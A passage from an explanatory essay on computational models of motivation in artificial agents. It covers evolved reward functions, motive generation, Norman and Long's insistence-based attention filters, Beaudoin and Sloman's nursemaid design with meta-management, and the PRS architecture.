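where *r* is a possible reward function, *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r* in an environment drawn at random, and *F* is the fitness of that history. A search for *r\** plays the role of evolution. It tries each reward function on many simulated lives and keeps the one with the highest average fitness.

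In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every time step at which it was not hungry. Water brought no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
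| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost 0.04 more reward per step if it was also thirsty, and with this small penalty it learned to go back and forth between food and water. Agents with the best reward function gained more fitness than agents whose rewards depended only on hunger. With a larger penalty, some agents found it so rewarding not to be thirsty that they ate too rarely.

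Another experiment, closer to the robot with the block, placed an agent in a grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box could contain food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could start eating as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn at that point that boxes were worth opening.

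These agents opened empty boxes without expecting food, which resembles play. But they did expect a better reward, so the experiment gives supporters of reward-based theories a working model of curiosity. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later extended the framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, but admitted that the computational meaning of intrinsic motivation "remains a murky and controversial subject". *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) brings the simulation closer to natural evolution by dropping the central search. Its agents inherit reward functions from their parents, and each agent's age and internal energy determine whether it reproduces or dies.

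### Can every motive be a reward in disguise?

Someone who explains motives by reward could reply to Sloman by redescribing his agent as maximising something, for instance one point of reward for each desire it fulfils. They could also argue that if evolution produced such a mechanism, it did so because the mechanism brought rewards.

The suggested redescription does not fit the robot with the block. An agent that wanted as many points as possible would try to acquire desires that were easy to fulfil. It might stay near a child who moved only small blocks, or avoid watching anyone do something difficult. The robot has no such tendency, because it copies whatever has just changed. A more complicated function could fit its behaviour exactly, such as one that gives a point for every action the robot takes and none for any other. But anyone could write a function like that for a falling rock,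 so we cannot use it to learn what goes on inside the robot.

Sloman defines a motive by what it does. Luck and d'Inverno report the same idea from his earlier work, where the key feature of a motive is its role in processing. The robot's desire is a motive because the chooser can select it, the planner works out how to fulfil it and the robot acts on the plan. Something that played this role would be a motive even if no reward had produced it. The claim that all motivation depends on reward is therefore informative only if it means that part of the system represents or predicts rewards and uses them to produce motives. In this sense, the claim is false of Sloman's agent.

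The reply about evolution confuses reward with fitness. Singh and colleagues separate them in their experiments, where the outer search uses fitness and the agent uses reward. Evolution could equally favour a copier because animals that had one learned useful skills and left more offspring, without needing to expect any reward. Similarly, blinking probably evolved because it protects the eyes, but people do not blink in expectation of a benefit.

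Reward-based designs still have an advantage over Sloman's small agent. The reward-based agent on the grid could learn to balance drinking against eating, whereas Sloman's robot with the block could run out of power while copying the child. Designers could fix this by adding a motive generator for low power and a comparator that puts power first. They could also combine the two approaches, so that motive generators supply the desires and learning from rewards influences which ones the system pursues.

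Sloman's example proves that a system can have motives without expecting rewards, but not that humans do. Singh and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people and animals do things for their own sake, even things their experience has never linked to satisfying a bodily need. This counts against the idea that such activities are rewarding only because they once led to food or comfort. It does not show whether the brain rewards exploration directly or has a mechanism that produces the desire to explore without any reward. To tell which, researchers would need to find out whether new desires still arise when the brain's reward signals are blocked.

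Psychologists have a related dispute about how to explain motives. They first used terms such as "hunger drive" for basic behaviour, and later added many others for more complex behaviour, such as the need for competence and the need to belong. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* calls for opening these "black boxes" to find the processes inside. Sheldon and Ryan (2025), in *Beyond reductionism*, reply that a computational approach of this kind cannot sufficiently explain what energises human behaviour. Sloman's agent supports the computational approach, since its four parts explain what it wants without a "need to imitate". But the agent is far too simple to show whether similar explanations would work for human ambition.

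### Choosing goals and making new ones

*Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) argues that autonomy depends on being able to choose among several top-level goals, whether or not the system made those goals itself. Someone who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if both goals existed beforehand. A chess computer, by contrast, has what the paper calls a "one-track mind" because it can only play chess.

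Covrigaru and Lindsay give two reasons for not requiring an autonomous system to create new goals. First, creating goals is too easy. A computer's operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a program, and a machine could generate goals at random, but neither ability would make a system autonomous. Second, a deterministic system can have no truly new goals, because its initial structure in some way determines every goal it will ever have. Any goal that appears later, they say, either comes from outside or is a subgoal of an existing goal.

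The robot with the block is a counterexample to this last claim. Nobody gave it the goal of moving the block from left to right, since the child was only playing, and the goal is not a subgoal of anything. Covrigaru and Lindsay might answer that the robot has a permanent goal of imitating what it sees, similar to the goals they call *homeostatic*. If a mother asks her son to wash the dishes in the sink, his goal ends when the dishes are clean. If a butler tells a maid to make sure that there are always clean dishes in the cupboard, her goal is homeostatic. It never ends, and each shortage creates a new task. Homeostatic goals explain hunger and battery charging well, because in both cases the system tries to maintain a certain state. The robot has no such state, and its store of desires includes no desire to imitate.

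Luck and d'Inverno come closer to Sloman by including the generation of goals in their definition of autonomy. They define four kinds of thing in a formal notation. An entity has attributes, an object can also perform actions, an agent also has goals, and an autonomous agent also has motivations from which it generates goals. An agent that is not autonomous can serve somebody else's goals. A table becomes an agent when a person uses it to support a computer, and a robot is an agent when it rivets panels onto a hull. The robot would be autonomous if it also had motivations such as hunger.

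In this scheme, a motivation can lead an agent to adopt goals, but does not itself describe a state of affairs to bring about. Luck and d'Inverno's example is greed, which may lead to the goal of robbing a bank if other motivations permit. Each motivation has a strength, which can be fixed or can vary, as hunger does. The agent also has a *goal base*, a store of known goals. To generate goals, it uses its motivations and current goals to score each set of goals in the base for "motivational effect", then adopts the set with the highest score.

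In an invented example, a robot's goal base contains recharging, with an effect of 8, and exploring a corridor, with an effect of 3. If the two goals do not interfere, the robot adopts both, for a combined effect of 11. If exploring would take it away from the charger and reduce the combined effect to 6, it adopts only recharging. The robot has to score sets of goals because scoring each goal separately would miss the conflict.

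This procedure is precise enough to program, but it selects goals more than it creates them. The agent can adopt only goals that are already in its goal base, so the robot with the block could acquire its desire only if someone had listed that movement in advance. The example of greed also combines two steps that Sloman separates. In his terms, greed would be a motive generator that produces a desire for more money, and robbing a bank would be a derived goal that a planner proposed as a means.

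Beaudoin and Sloman's objection that some motives have no common scale also applies to Luck and d'Inverno's use of a single number. Luck and d'Inverno's agent chooses the goals that would most affect its motivations, which brings it closer to the reward-based view than Sloman's small agent, whose chooser can simply take the latest desire. But Luck and d'Inverno's agent does not learn its scores from experience, so it expects no reward in the reinforcement learning sense.

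## How a motive gets attention

Luck and d'Inverno's agent chooses its goals by scoring sets of them. This is easy with two goals, but the computer scientist Timothy Norman gave a simulated warehouse robot 29 goals, which form more than 500 million sets. In his doctoral thesis at University College London, *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (1997), Norman points out that finding the best combination of goals to attend to is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of goals grows.

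Even when a robot considers only one goal at a time, doing so interrupts its other thinking. A robot that is planning a delivery has to put the plan aside, at least briefly, to consider whether to recharge, because both jobs use the same memory and reasoning. If it does this for every motive it has, it may never finish a plan. Norman calls this cognitive overload. The first selection has to come from a process that uses far less memory and reasoning, because thinking carefully about which motives deserve attention would use up the same resources.

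Simon gave no rule for choosing between urgent needs. Sloman's designs do this with two mechanisms. One assigns each motive a degree of insistence, and the other uses that insistence to filter motives.

### Insistence and the filter

*Insistence* is a motive's power to get attention. The mechanism that generates a motive also quickly estimates how important and urgent the motive is, and this estimate sets its insistence. A *filter* then compares the insistence with a threshold, which can rise and fall. If the insistence reaches the threshold, the motive gets through and the system considers it. Otherwise the motive waits, and it may get through later if it becomes more insistent or the threshold drops. The system may still reject or postpone a motive that gets through.

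The estimate has to be fast because the system makes one for every motive, including the many it will never consider, and because some motives are worth acting on for only a few seconds. It therefore depends on signs that are easy to check, such as how loud a noise is or how close a deadline is. Further thought might show that the noise is harmless, but it would take up the attention that the filter is supposed to protect. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, like the crude monitors in the 1981 argument.

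### Buying bread and unwanted thoughts

In *Multiple Personality and Computational Models*, a paper from the early 1990s, Boden argues that the everyday words "strong" and "weak" are not enough to describe a motive, and distinguishes urgency, insistence and importance. In Boden's examples, a motive to buy bread is urgent when the bakery is about to shut, a motive to find a local shop that sells one's favourite bread may be insistent, and a motive to eat some food every day is important.

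Boden uses a different motive for each property, but a single motive can also have them in different combinations at different times. Suppose a man needs bread for his children's supper. Buying it is equally important all day, but becomes urgent only as the bakery's closing time approaches. If he is then absorbed in a conversation and nothing reminds him of the bread, the motive is important and urgent but not insistent. The next day he walks past the bakery with a fresh loaf already in his bag, and the smell makes him think about buying another. The motive is now insistent, but neither important nor urgent.

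Luc Beaudoin, who wrote his 1994 doctoral thesis on goal processing, adds a fourth property, *intensity*. He defines it as a motivator's tendency to produce action, whereas insistence is its tendency to take up attention and other mental resources. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, he gives the example of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps having thoughts of harming someone they love. The thoughts are highly insistent, but their intensity is very low because the person is horrified by them and has little or no inclination to act on them. The opposite case is the urge to pull a hand away from a hot stove, which is intense but may not occupy the mind once the hand is safe.

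The intrusive thought also shows why a filter needs more than a good threshold. The person has already considered and rejected the thought, perhaps hundreds of times, but rejecting it does not make it less insistent. Beaudoin uses the term "perturbance" for the state in which insistent motives keep disrupting attention in this way.

### An illustration with three motives

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot is cleaning a hotel kitchen at night, and its filter has a threshold of 3. When it picks up a pan of hot oil, the threshold rises to 7, because a distraction could now cause an injury. While carrying the pan, it acquires three new motives. The table gives each motive's insistence and, on the same scale, the score it would receive if the robot had time to assess it carefully.

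| Motive | Insistence | Careful score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the night porter, who has stepped into the robot's path | 9 | 10 | The motive gets through, and the robot stops in time |
| Find out what crashed in the next room | 8 | 1 | The motive gets through, and the robot turns and spills the oil |
| Close a leaking gas valve | 4 | 10 | The motive stays out, and gas fills the kitchen |

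The robot was right to stop for the porter. The crash was only a stack of trays falling, but it received a high estimate because the quick estimate depended on loudness. The gas leak received a low estimate because the sensor had detected only a trace of gas.

If the threshold had stayed at 3, the robot would have considered the gas leak, but it would also have turned towards the crash and might have stopped for a dirty spoon. With a threshold of 8.5, it would have ignored the crash and still avoided the porter, but it would have missed the leak. With a threshold of 9.5, it would also have walked into the porter.

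No threshold gives the right result for all three motives, because any threshold low enough to let in the gas leak also lets in the crash. A filter can separate the motives that deserve attention from the rest only if every motive that deserves attention is more insistent than every motive that doesn't. The designer could improve the estimates, for instance by giving any trace of gas an insistence of 9, but then the robot might drop its work whenever a cook lit the stove.

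The spilled oil also shows that an interruption can do harm even if the robot rejects the motive a moment later. Norman reports that Beaudoin's thesis distinguishes a "busy" situation from an "acute" one, in which "a split second distraction could have drastic consequences". Carrying hot oil is acute, while preparing a long list of orders is only busy, since a brief distraction causes only a short delay. Beaudoin suggested that busyness depends on the number of goals and on how important and urgent the current ones are, but Norman found no concrete specification of how these should set the threshold, so he tried to supply one.

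### How Norman and Long's alarms work

Norman developed the design with his colleague Derek Long. In *Alarms* (1995), they described a warehouse robot that creates goals in two ways. Some goals come from decisions, such as whether to accept a customer's order. Others come from *replenishment*, an automatic process that brings back a recurring goal, such as restocking a product every Thursday. Both processes are motive generators in Sloman's sense, but replenishment saves the robot from reasoning about the same goal every week.

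Each goal has an *alarm*, a number that changes over time. When the number reaches the threshold, the robot considers the goal. Norman and Long call this number "intensity", but it is a measure of insistence because it controls access to attention, not the tendency to act.

The calculation uses the goal's importance, *I*, and two times. One is the earliest time at which it makes sense to act, *a*. The other is the latest safe starting time, *b*, which is the deadline minus the time the work should take. In the simplest case, insistence is zero before *a* and equal to *I* after *b*. At any time *t* in between, it is

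*I* × (*t* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

One order in Norman's simulation had an importance of 10. The robot could start on it from 9:00, and the customer was due at 18:00. The work would take half an hour, so the latest safe start was 17:30. At 14:00, five of the eight and a half hours between 9:00 and 17:30 had passed, so the insistence was 10 × 5 / 8.5, or about 5.9. This was above the threshold of 5.5, so the robot considered the order but decided to wait.

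Norman's design then resets the goal's insistence to zero and lets it rise again, faster than before. Without this step, the order would have interrupted the robot at every check, much as an intrusive thought interrupts a person. By 17:00 the order's insistence had risen to 7.9, above the threshold of 6, and the robot took on the order an hour before its deadline.

Events can also change a goal's insistence. At 6:00 on the simulated morning, restocking coffee had an insistence of 0.9. The robot then decided to order frozen pizza and other goods. Because it could order coffee at the same time, the insistence of restocking coffee jumped to its maximum of 7. The alarm reaches its maximum earlier if the goal is in danger, or if a plan will keep the robot busy when it should be working on the goal.

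Norman controls the threshold with feedback, as a thermostat controls a heater. The robot first estimates how many goals it has time to consider, and the estimate falls as it commits more of the near future to its current plans. The threshold rises when too many goals get through and drops when too few do. For example, if 20 goals are waiting and two exceed the threshold, the robot considers two at each check. If the number waiting doubles to 40, it would have to consider four, so the threshold rises until only two of the 40 exceed it.

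With feedback alone, a robot busy with trivial work would ignore important goals. Norman therefore caps the threshold at the average importance of the actions in the robot's plan, with earlier actions counting for more. He and Long illustrate the role of importance with a story used by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, in which Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley wants to save her. In their version, Dudley is also hungry. While he is rescuing Nell, the threshold is high and lunch can't distract him. If he notices Nell while eating lunch, the cap is low because lunch is not very important, so the motive to save her exceeds the threshold however busy he is.

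The ceiling ensures that a goal more important than it will get through by its latest safe starting time, because a goal's insistence eventually reaches its importance. This holds only if the robot has estimated the importance and the times correctly and checks its alarms often enough. The gas leak in the kitchen would still go unnoticed, because the robot misjudged its importance.

Norman and Long's paper includes a short example on a time scale from 0 to 50. A customer arrives early, at time 20, which endangers the goal of having the order ready, so the goal's insistence jumps above the threshold. The robot starts on the order and the threshold rises. The goal of restocking the warehouse reaches its maximum insistence at about 35 but does not get the robot's attention. The robot finishes the order at 38, the threshold drops, and restocking gets attention at 50.

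### A day in the simulated warehouse

A longer test in Norman's thesis runs from 6:00 on a Monday to 5:00 on Tuesday. The robot starts with 29 goals and is already working on one of them. Tidying a room has an importance of 5, restocking has 7, checking a room's temperature has 8, and recharging and most orders have 10. The program calculates the insistence of every waiting goal 27 times, mostly an hour apart, while the threshold varies between 2.5 and 7.5.

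The filter allowed one valuable interruption. By 14:00, the robot had found a fault in a freezer and created the goal of saving the stock, with an importance of 12. The work would take half an hour, and the deadline was 14:40. At 14:05, the goal's insistence was 6, just above the threshold of 5.5, and the robot took it on. By 15:00, the stock was safe.

This success depended partly on when Norman ran the checks. He chose the times to bring out particular kinds of behaviour, and the check at 14:05 was one of only two not on the hour or half-hour. With hourly checks, the robot would have first considered the freezer at 15:00, twenty minutes after the deadline. More frequent checks would solve the problem, but the filter would then require more processing.

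The filter also kept out a minor goal, tidying room E. This goal reached its maximum insistence of 5 at 14:00, but the threshold stayed above 5 until 20:00 because the robot had orders to prepare. Norman presents this as the filter working as intended. His printouts give two different deadlines for the goal, but the insistence values match only the earlier one, 16:00. The robot therefore first considered tidying the room four hours after the deadline. Tidying late does little harm, but the filter could delay any minor goal in this way, including one that is worthless after its deadline.

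When work was slack, the robot became easier to distract. By 22:00 the threshold had dropped to 4, and the robot decided to tidy another room six hours before it had to start. Norman compares this behaviour with studies of how people remember what they intend to do. In a diary study, people were more likely to remember an intention while doing something that needed less attention, which fits a lower threshold. Like the robot, people also remember their goals more often as the time to act approaches. But people sometimes use quiet moments to think about tasks they can't start until later, and the robot never does this. This mismatch matters less than whether the filter helps a robot, because Norman did not intend the design as a model of human memory.

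In Norman's simulation, the alarm calculations brought up goals in a mostly sensible order when someone supplied suitable thresholds. The run did not test the feedback rule, because the program received each threshold as an input. It also did not test whether the filter prevents the planner from becoming overloaded, because Norman worked out by hand what the planner and sensors would do and which goals the robot would take on. He did not run the same day without a filter or with a fixed threshold. A proper test would do both with a working planner, and would count the missed deadlines and the time spent on planning.

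Norman identifies several drawbacks of the filter. Because it keeps goals from the planner, the robot may plan one errand, set off, and only then remember another that it should have done first. More seriously, its current plan may be about to make a waiting goal impossible. The danger raises the goal's insistence to the maximum, but if the threshold is even higher, the robot carries on and only later discovers damage that a moment's thought could have prevented.

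The design also doesn't filter requests before they reach the robot's attention. The robot has to think about each customer's request before it can create a goal, and the alarms filter only goals that already exist. A hundred requests in an hour could therefore overload the robot before any alarm went off. Norman suggests extending the alarms to cover decisions about whether to create a goal, and notes that Beaudoin and Sloman's architecture already filters situations that might call for one.

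All these calculations take importance as given. Norman assigned each type of goal a fixed importance value and did not explain how a robot would calculate it. He also acknowledged Beaudoin and Sloman's objection to putting all motives on one scale.

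## How motives are assessed, scheduled and dropped

Once a motive gets past the filter, the system must decide how much it matters, when to deal with it and when to drop it. Beaudoin and Sloman studied these decisions in an imaginary nursery for robots, which Sloman had described in an unpublished manuscript in 1986. In their 1991 proposal, they turned it into a specification for a program. They thought the psychological theories of the time were not detailed enough to explain how people process motives, and that none had been tested on a task as hard as running this nursery.

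### The nursery

Baby robots arrive in the nursery, wander about and leave when they are old enough. Fences and walls divide the nursery into play areas, with gates between them, and ditches surround the site. A baby can die by falling into a ditch or running out of battery. Overcrowding makes some babies violent, and they injure others until they have spent time alone. Injured and sick babies recover in an infirmary only while a nanny is there, and they recover more slowly when it holds more than three babies.

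The nannies are simple mobile robots. Most can carry one baby at a time, and they can see through fences but not through walls. They cannot communicate with one another, but they send signals to the nursemaid, a more intelligent machine outside the nursery. The nursemaid cannot move, so it acts only by sending commands to the nannies. Its job is to keep as many babies as possible safe and well. It cannot respond to every signal, because it usually cannot evaluate one goal while planning for another, and new problems arise while it is thinking.

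Solving one problem may also create another. A nanny that takes a baby to the recharge point may overcrowd the area there and leave the area it came from unwatched.

### One low battery

Every signal has an intensity, a sender and a description of the problem. The sender calculates the intensity with a simple rule, and the intensity determines how insistent the resulting motive is. For example, a low-battery signal intensifies as the charge falls, and a signal about a baby near a ditch intensifies as the baby gets closer to the ditch. Beaudoin and Sloman illustrate the process with three signals.

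| Time | Sender | Problem | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nursemaid | Area 2 holds four babies, one more than is safe | 3 |
| 14 | A nanny | Baby Bi has a low battery | 4 |
| 16 | Nursemaid | Baby Bc is missing | 5 |

The nursemaid sends some signals to itself because no nanny could detect the problem. For example, if a baby wanders into an area with no nanny, the nursemaid can infer this when nobody reports seeing the baby.

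The nursemaid first deals with the crowding by telling a nanny to move a baby from area 2 to area 1. It then starts to consider Bi's battery. Meanwhile, a parallel process detects that Bc has disappeared from the nursemaid's record of the nursery. Bc is an old baby, which makes the signal intense, and the nursemaid stops working on Bi. It asks every nanny to report what it can see, and plans to send out a search a little later if Bc is still missing.

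The nursemaid then returns to Bi and tells a nanny to carry it to the recharge point in area 4. To avoid overcrowding area 4, it has another nanny take a baby from there to area 3. There is still no news of Bc, so it sends a third nanny to the only section that nobody has checked.

Bi loses little from this interruption, because the nursemaid can ask for reports quickly and has to wait for the answers anyway. A baby called Ba, whose battery is also low, may lose more, because the nursemaid pays no attention to Ba while dealing with the others. Beaudoin and Sloman do not say what happens to Ba.

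They also do not explain why the nursemaid deals with the crowding before the low battery, even though the battery signal is more intense. The crowding signal came first, but that would be a poor reason to make a baby with a failing battery wait. Intensity helps a motive get the nursemaid's attention, but the nursemaid needs a better assessment to decide between motives that already have her attention.

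### Importance, urgency, cost and opportunity

Beaudoin and Sloman propose that the nursemaid assess goals on four dimensions. One is *importance*, which depends on rules that order goals by how desirable they are. A goal has derived importance if it is a means to something else that is important, and how much it has depends partly on whether there are alternatives. For example, saving Bi may matter a lot, but having one particular nanny carry it matters little if another nanny is just as close. A goal has non-derived importance if it concerns something that matters to the agent for its own sake, such as a friend's welfare.

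*Urgency* relates importance and cost to time. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency applies to goals that an agent can achieve more or less well depending on when it acts. For example, a student may lose five points for each day that a paper is late. In a third case, the risk of a loss grows with time, but the loss itself is all or nothing. The longer someone leaves a bicycle unlocked, the more likely it is to be stolen.

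Urgency does not always rise as time passes. A gardener who misses the sowing season can wait until the next one. Norman's simplest alarm, which rises steadily towards a latest safe starting time, fits the example of the train better than those of the seeds or the late paper.

The *cost* of a goal is what the agent would have to use or give up to pursue it, including planning time and other goals. Beaudoin and Sloman contrast this with Prolog, a programming language that tries to prove goals in a fixed order. Without extra machinery, a Prolog program cannot reject a goal for requiring too much work.

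An *opportunity* is a situation that makes one or more goals easier to achieve. If a nanny is already carrying one baby past the recharge point, the nursemaid might use the same trip to recharge the nanny. A minor goal can then temporarily take priority over a major one, because the major goal can wait and the opportunity will not last.

None of these dimensions is enough to put goals in order. Suppose a student has two late essays. The first loses five points a day and needs four days of work, while the second loses three points a day and needs one day of work. If the student finishes the first essay before starting the second, the first loses 20 points and the second 15, a total of 35. In the opposite order, the first loses 25 and the second 3, a total of 28. The student should start with the less urgent essay because it takes only one day.

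### Deciding what to think about

The student in this example has time to compare the two orders, but the nursemaid often lacks time for such comparisons, so it also has to decide which goals to assess or plan for, and when. Beaudoin and Sloman call this *deliberation scheduling*, and distinguish it from deciding the order of actions. The nursemaid could think about Bc before Bi and still send help to Bi first.

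Deliberation scheduling has to be quick, since it uses time that could go into planning. It runs alongside the assessment of goals so that it can cut an assessment short. If a baby is about to roll into a ditch, the nursemaid can skip estimating how long planning will take and start planning. When time is short, assessment depends on rules of thumb, but these are separate from the even faster rules that set insistence.

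Plans can also be incomplete. Beaudoin and Sloman adopt the idea of an "anytime algorithm" from the AI researchers Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, which produces a usable answer whenever it has to stop and a better one if it has more time. An interrupted nursemaid could send a nanny in roughly the right direction and finish the plan while the nanny is moving.

The nursemaid could also leave some decisions to the nannies. It might tell a nanny to take the baby nearest the gate, without working out which baby that is. If it also lets the nanny choose a route, the nanny may carry the baby through a crowded area, because nannies do not know how many babies each area holds. Beaudoin and Sloman accept that worse plans of this kind are sometimes worthwhile because they leave the nursemaid more time to think.

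### Can one scale rank every goal?

The student's problem is easy to solve because the losses on both essays are measured in points. In Beaudoin and Sloman's view, goals that serve health and friendship have no such common measure, so they form a *partial order*, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

Suppose that going for a run scores 5 for health and 2 for friendship, and visiting a friend scores 3 for health and 4 for friendship. One goal ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither the run nor the visit ranks above the other.

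The run and the visit are not tied. If better weather raises the run's health score to 6, the run ranks above its original version but still not above the visit. If each goal had a single number and the two were equal, any improvement to the run would put it ahead. No assignment of single numbers can therefore reproduce this pattern.

A defender of utility theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, could reply that the theory does not require an agent to calculate anything. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, one can describe the agent as maximising the average value of a single quantity, utility. A committee member who refuses to tolerate discrimination could therefore fit the theory.

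However, the theorem assumes that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Beaudoin and Sloman deny this, so the theorem cannot refute them. A defender of utility theory needs a separate reason why agents should meet this condition.

One possible reason is that agents have to act. If only one nanny is free and two babies need help, the nursemaid must send it to one of them. But the nursemaid could choose without a ranking, for example at random or by taking the latest request.

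A better reason is that an agent with unranked options can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose someone gives up the run (5 for health, 2 for friendship) for the visit (3 and 4), and then gives up the visit for a shorter run (4 and 2). Neither trade violates a ranking, because the options in each pair are unranked. Yet the shorter run is worse than the original run for health and no better for friendship. This could not happen to someone who ranked every option on a single scale and only accepted options at least as good as the one they gave up.

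An agent whose options are only partly ordered can avoid this loss by keeping its current choice until another option ranks above it. A partial order is therefore workable with this rule, but the agent's final choice may depend on which option it considered first.

Beaudoin and Sloman add that using several dimensions, such as urgency and importance, can produce a partial order. This is less convincing, because urgency describes how the benefit of acting changes with time. A system that can measure the benefit can therefore also work out how much a delay would reduce it, as the student did.

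The nursery is also a poor example of goals that have no common scale. The nursemaid's job is to keep as many babies well as it can, so it could in principle compare any two actions by how many babies each would probably save, adjusted for its preference for older, faster and healthier babies. This would make every rescue a means to one overall aim, although Beaudoin and Sloman treat the care of each baby as a separate source of top-level motives. A nursemaid that also cared about keeping promises would test their claim better. Even with a common scale, the nursemaid would rarely have time for the full calculation and would still need rules of thumb.

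### Returning to a goal or giving it up

When the nursemaid breaks off its work on Bi, it has to store its partial plan or start again later. But a stored plan may go out of date. If the plan was to carry Bi through an empty area that has since filled up, the nursemaid may do better to make a new plan. Beaudoin and Sloman therefore require it to decide each time whether resuming is worthwhile.

It must also notice when a problem has disappeared. If it is planning to rescue a baby from the edge of a ditch and the baby wanders back to safety, it should stop planning and free the nanny for other work.

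Abandoning one goal can affect other goals. If Bi dies on the way to the recharge point, the nursemaid should cancel the trip and reconsider moving the other baby out of area 4, since it ordered that move only to make room for Bi. The move is still useful if area 4 is overcrowded anyway. To work this out, the nursemaid needs a record of which actions serve which motives, like the index in Sloman's 1978 design.

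A rejected motive may also come back. The nannies can send the same signal many times, even after the nursemaid has dealt with the problem or decided to ignore it. The nursemaid needs to remember its decision so that it does not repeat the whole assessment, but it must be able to revise that decision if the situation changes. For example, recharging a low battery may have become urgent since the nursemaid postponed it ten minutes ago.

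### Thinking about one's own thinking

*Management* processes assess motives, plan for them, schedule them and drop them, while *meta-management* processes monitor and control management. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994) summarised the University of Birmingham research project that included both ideas. Beaudoin developed them in his doctoral thesis of the same year, which included NML1, a more detailed design for the nursemaid.

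Management can go wrong even when every step seems reasonable. Lett (2023), in *Meta management as a clearer explanation of consciousness*, lists several faults that Beaudoin's thesis identified, and the nursery can illustrate them:

- **Oscillation:** the nursemaid decides to help Bi, changes its decision in favour of Ba, and then changes it back.
- **Digression:** it starts with Bi's battery, goes on to consider how to reorganise area 4, and loses track of Bi.
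- **Maundering:** it compares two almost identical routes for so long that it never chooses one.
- **Excessive multitasking:** it begins plans for ten babies and finishes none of them.
- **Disruption by insistent goals:** it cannot finish a plan because the same signal keeps interrupting.

A system can detect these faults only if it keeps a record of its own thinking. Each time the nursemaid switches from Bi to Ba, it may have a good reason, such as a new report about Ba's charge. The problem becomes visible only when the system detects that this is the fifth switch in a minute. Meta-management could then make the nursemaid keep to its latest decision for a while.

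Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, places meta-management in an architecture alongside reactive and deliberative control. The reactive part responds as soon as its conditions are met, and cannot construct and compare alternative actions before acting. The deliberative part can, which helps in new situations, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With ten kinds of command, there are a million sequences of six. Reactive circuits each have their own job and can run side by side, while the deliberative part uses the same general machinery for many tasks. Practice can ease the load on that machinery by moving skills into the reactive part, as when someone learns to drive a car.

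The meta-management part checks deliberation against general aims, such as not wasting time on insoluble problems and not letting one goal spoil another. Sloman argues that a system needs such checks partly because its store of plans keeps growing. A search method that worked well with twenty plans may be too slow with twenty thousand.

Sloman argues that meta-management, the third layer, could apply its methods to itself, so it would not need an endless stack of further layers to manage it. The system still could not monitor everything. Fast circuits may be too hard to observe in detail, so the third layer may receive only simplified and possibly misleading reports. Sloman compares its position to that of senior managers in a large organisation.

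Much of this work remained on paper. Beaudoin was still implementing the nursemaid when he and Sloman wrote their proposal in October 1991, so the story of Bi and Bc describes what they expected a program to do. In 1994, Sloman and colleagues described their designs as "broad and shallow", meaning that they combined many abilities but implemented most of them in little depth. In 1996, Sloman wrote that the group's implementations "inevitably lag far behind the speculation". *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) presents its architecture as an early step towards a deeper one and does not claim that the human mind contains it.

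Writing such a specification can reveal missing parts, such as the record of which actions serve which motives, but not how many babies would survive or whether meta-management would save more of them than it would lose by taking up time.

### A system that managed its reasoning

Other researchers were building programs that acted quickly because they deliberated little. Beaudoin and Sloman discuss CROS, a simulated pedestrian that crosses a four-lane road by moving left, moving right or stopping. Its one lasting goal is to reach the other side, and it sometimes has a brief goal of avoiding a car. They also discuss James Firby's "reactive action packages", independent processes that each pursue one goal. A package stops when it has achieved its goal, has tried every available method, or no longer meets the conditions for running. These rules resemble Simon's, but they do not let the system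 reject a goal because another matters more.

The Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, came closer to the nursemaid, and Beaudoin based NML1 on it. *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) describes its four main parts: a store of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of plans, and a structure that holds the plans it has chosen to carry out. In each short cycle, new beliefs and goals make certain plans applicable, and PRS chooses one, then carries out a single step of one of its chosen plans. It checks for new events after every step, so it can detect an emergency even during a long plan.

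Some plans in the library are *metalevel plans*, which act on the system's own beliefs, goals and chosen plans. If PRS controlled the nursery and had two plans for recharging Bi, it would record the belief that both applied, which could trigger a metalevel plan for choosing between them. If two metalevel plans applied, a further one could choose between those. When no more metalevel plans apply, PRS picks at random from the last set it found.

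In this design, a metalevel plan can do management, such as choosing how to recharge Bi, or meta-management, such as limiting the time for making that choice. Both kinds have the same format as ordinary plans, so PRS needs no separate machinery for each level. Sloman later proposed something similar for his third layer.

PRS also limits the number of choices it has to make by normally keeping to its chosen method for achieving a goal until that method fails, even if a better one becomes available. This rule guards against some kinds of oscillation, but it also means that PRS misses opportunities. Designers can add metalevel plans that reopen such decisions. PRS acts boldly when it has few of these plans, but with many it becomes cautious and spends a lot of time deciding.

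Ingrand and Georgeff could calculate how long PRS might take to notice an event. Let *p* be the length of its longest single step, *n* the largest number of events per second, and *t* the time it needs to find the applicable plans for one event. During a delay of *D* seconds, up to *nD* events may arrive, and PRS needs *t* seconds for each of them. The longest delay is therefore

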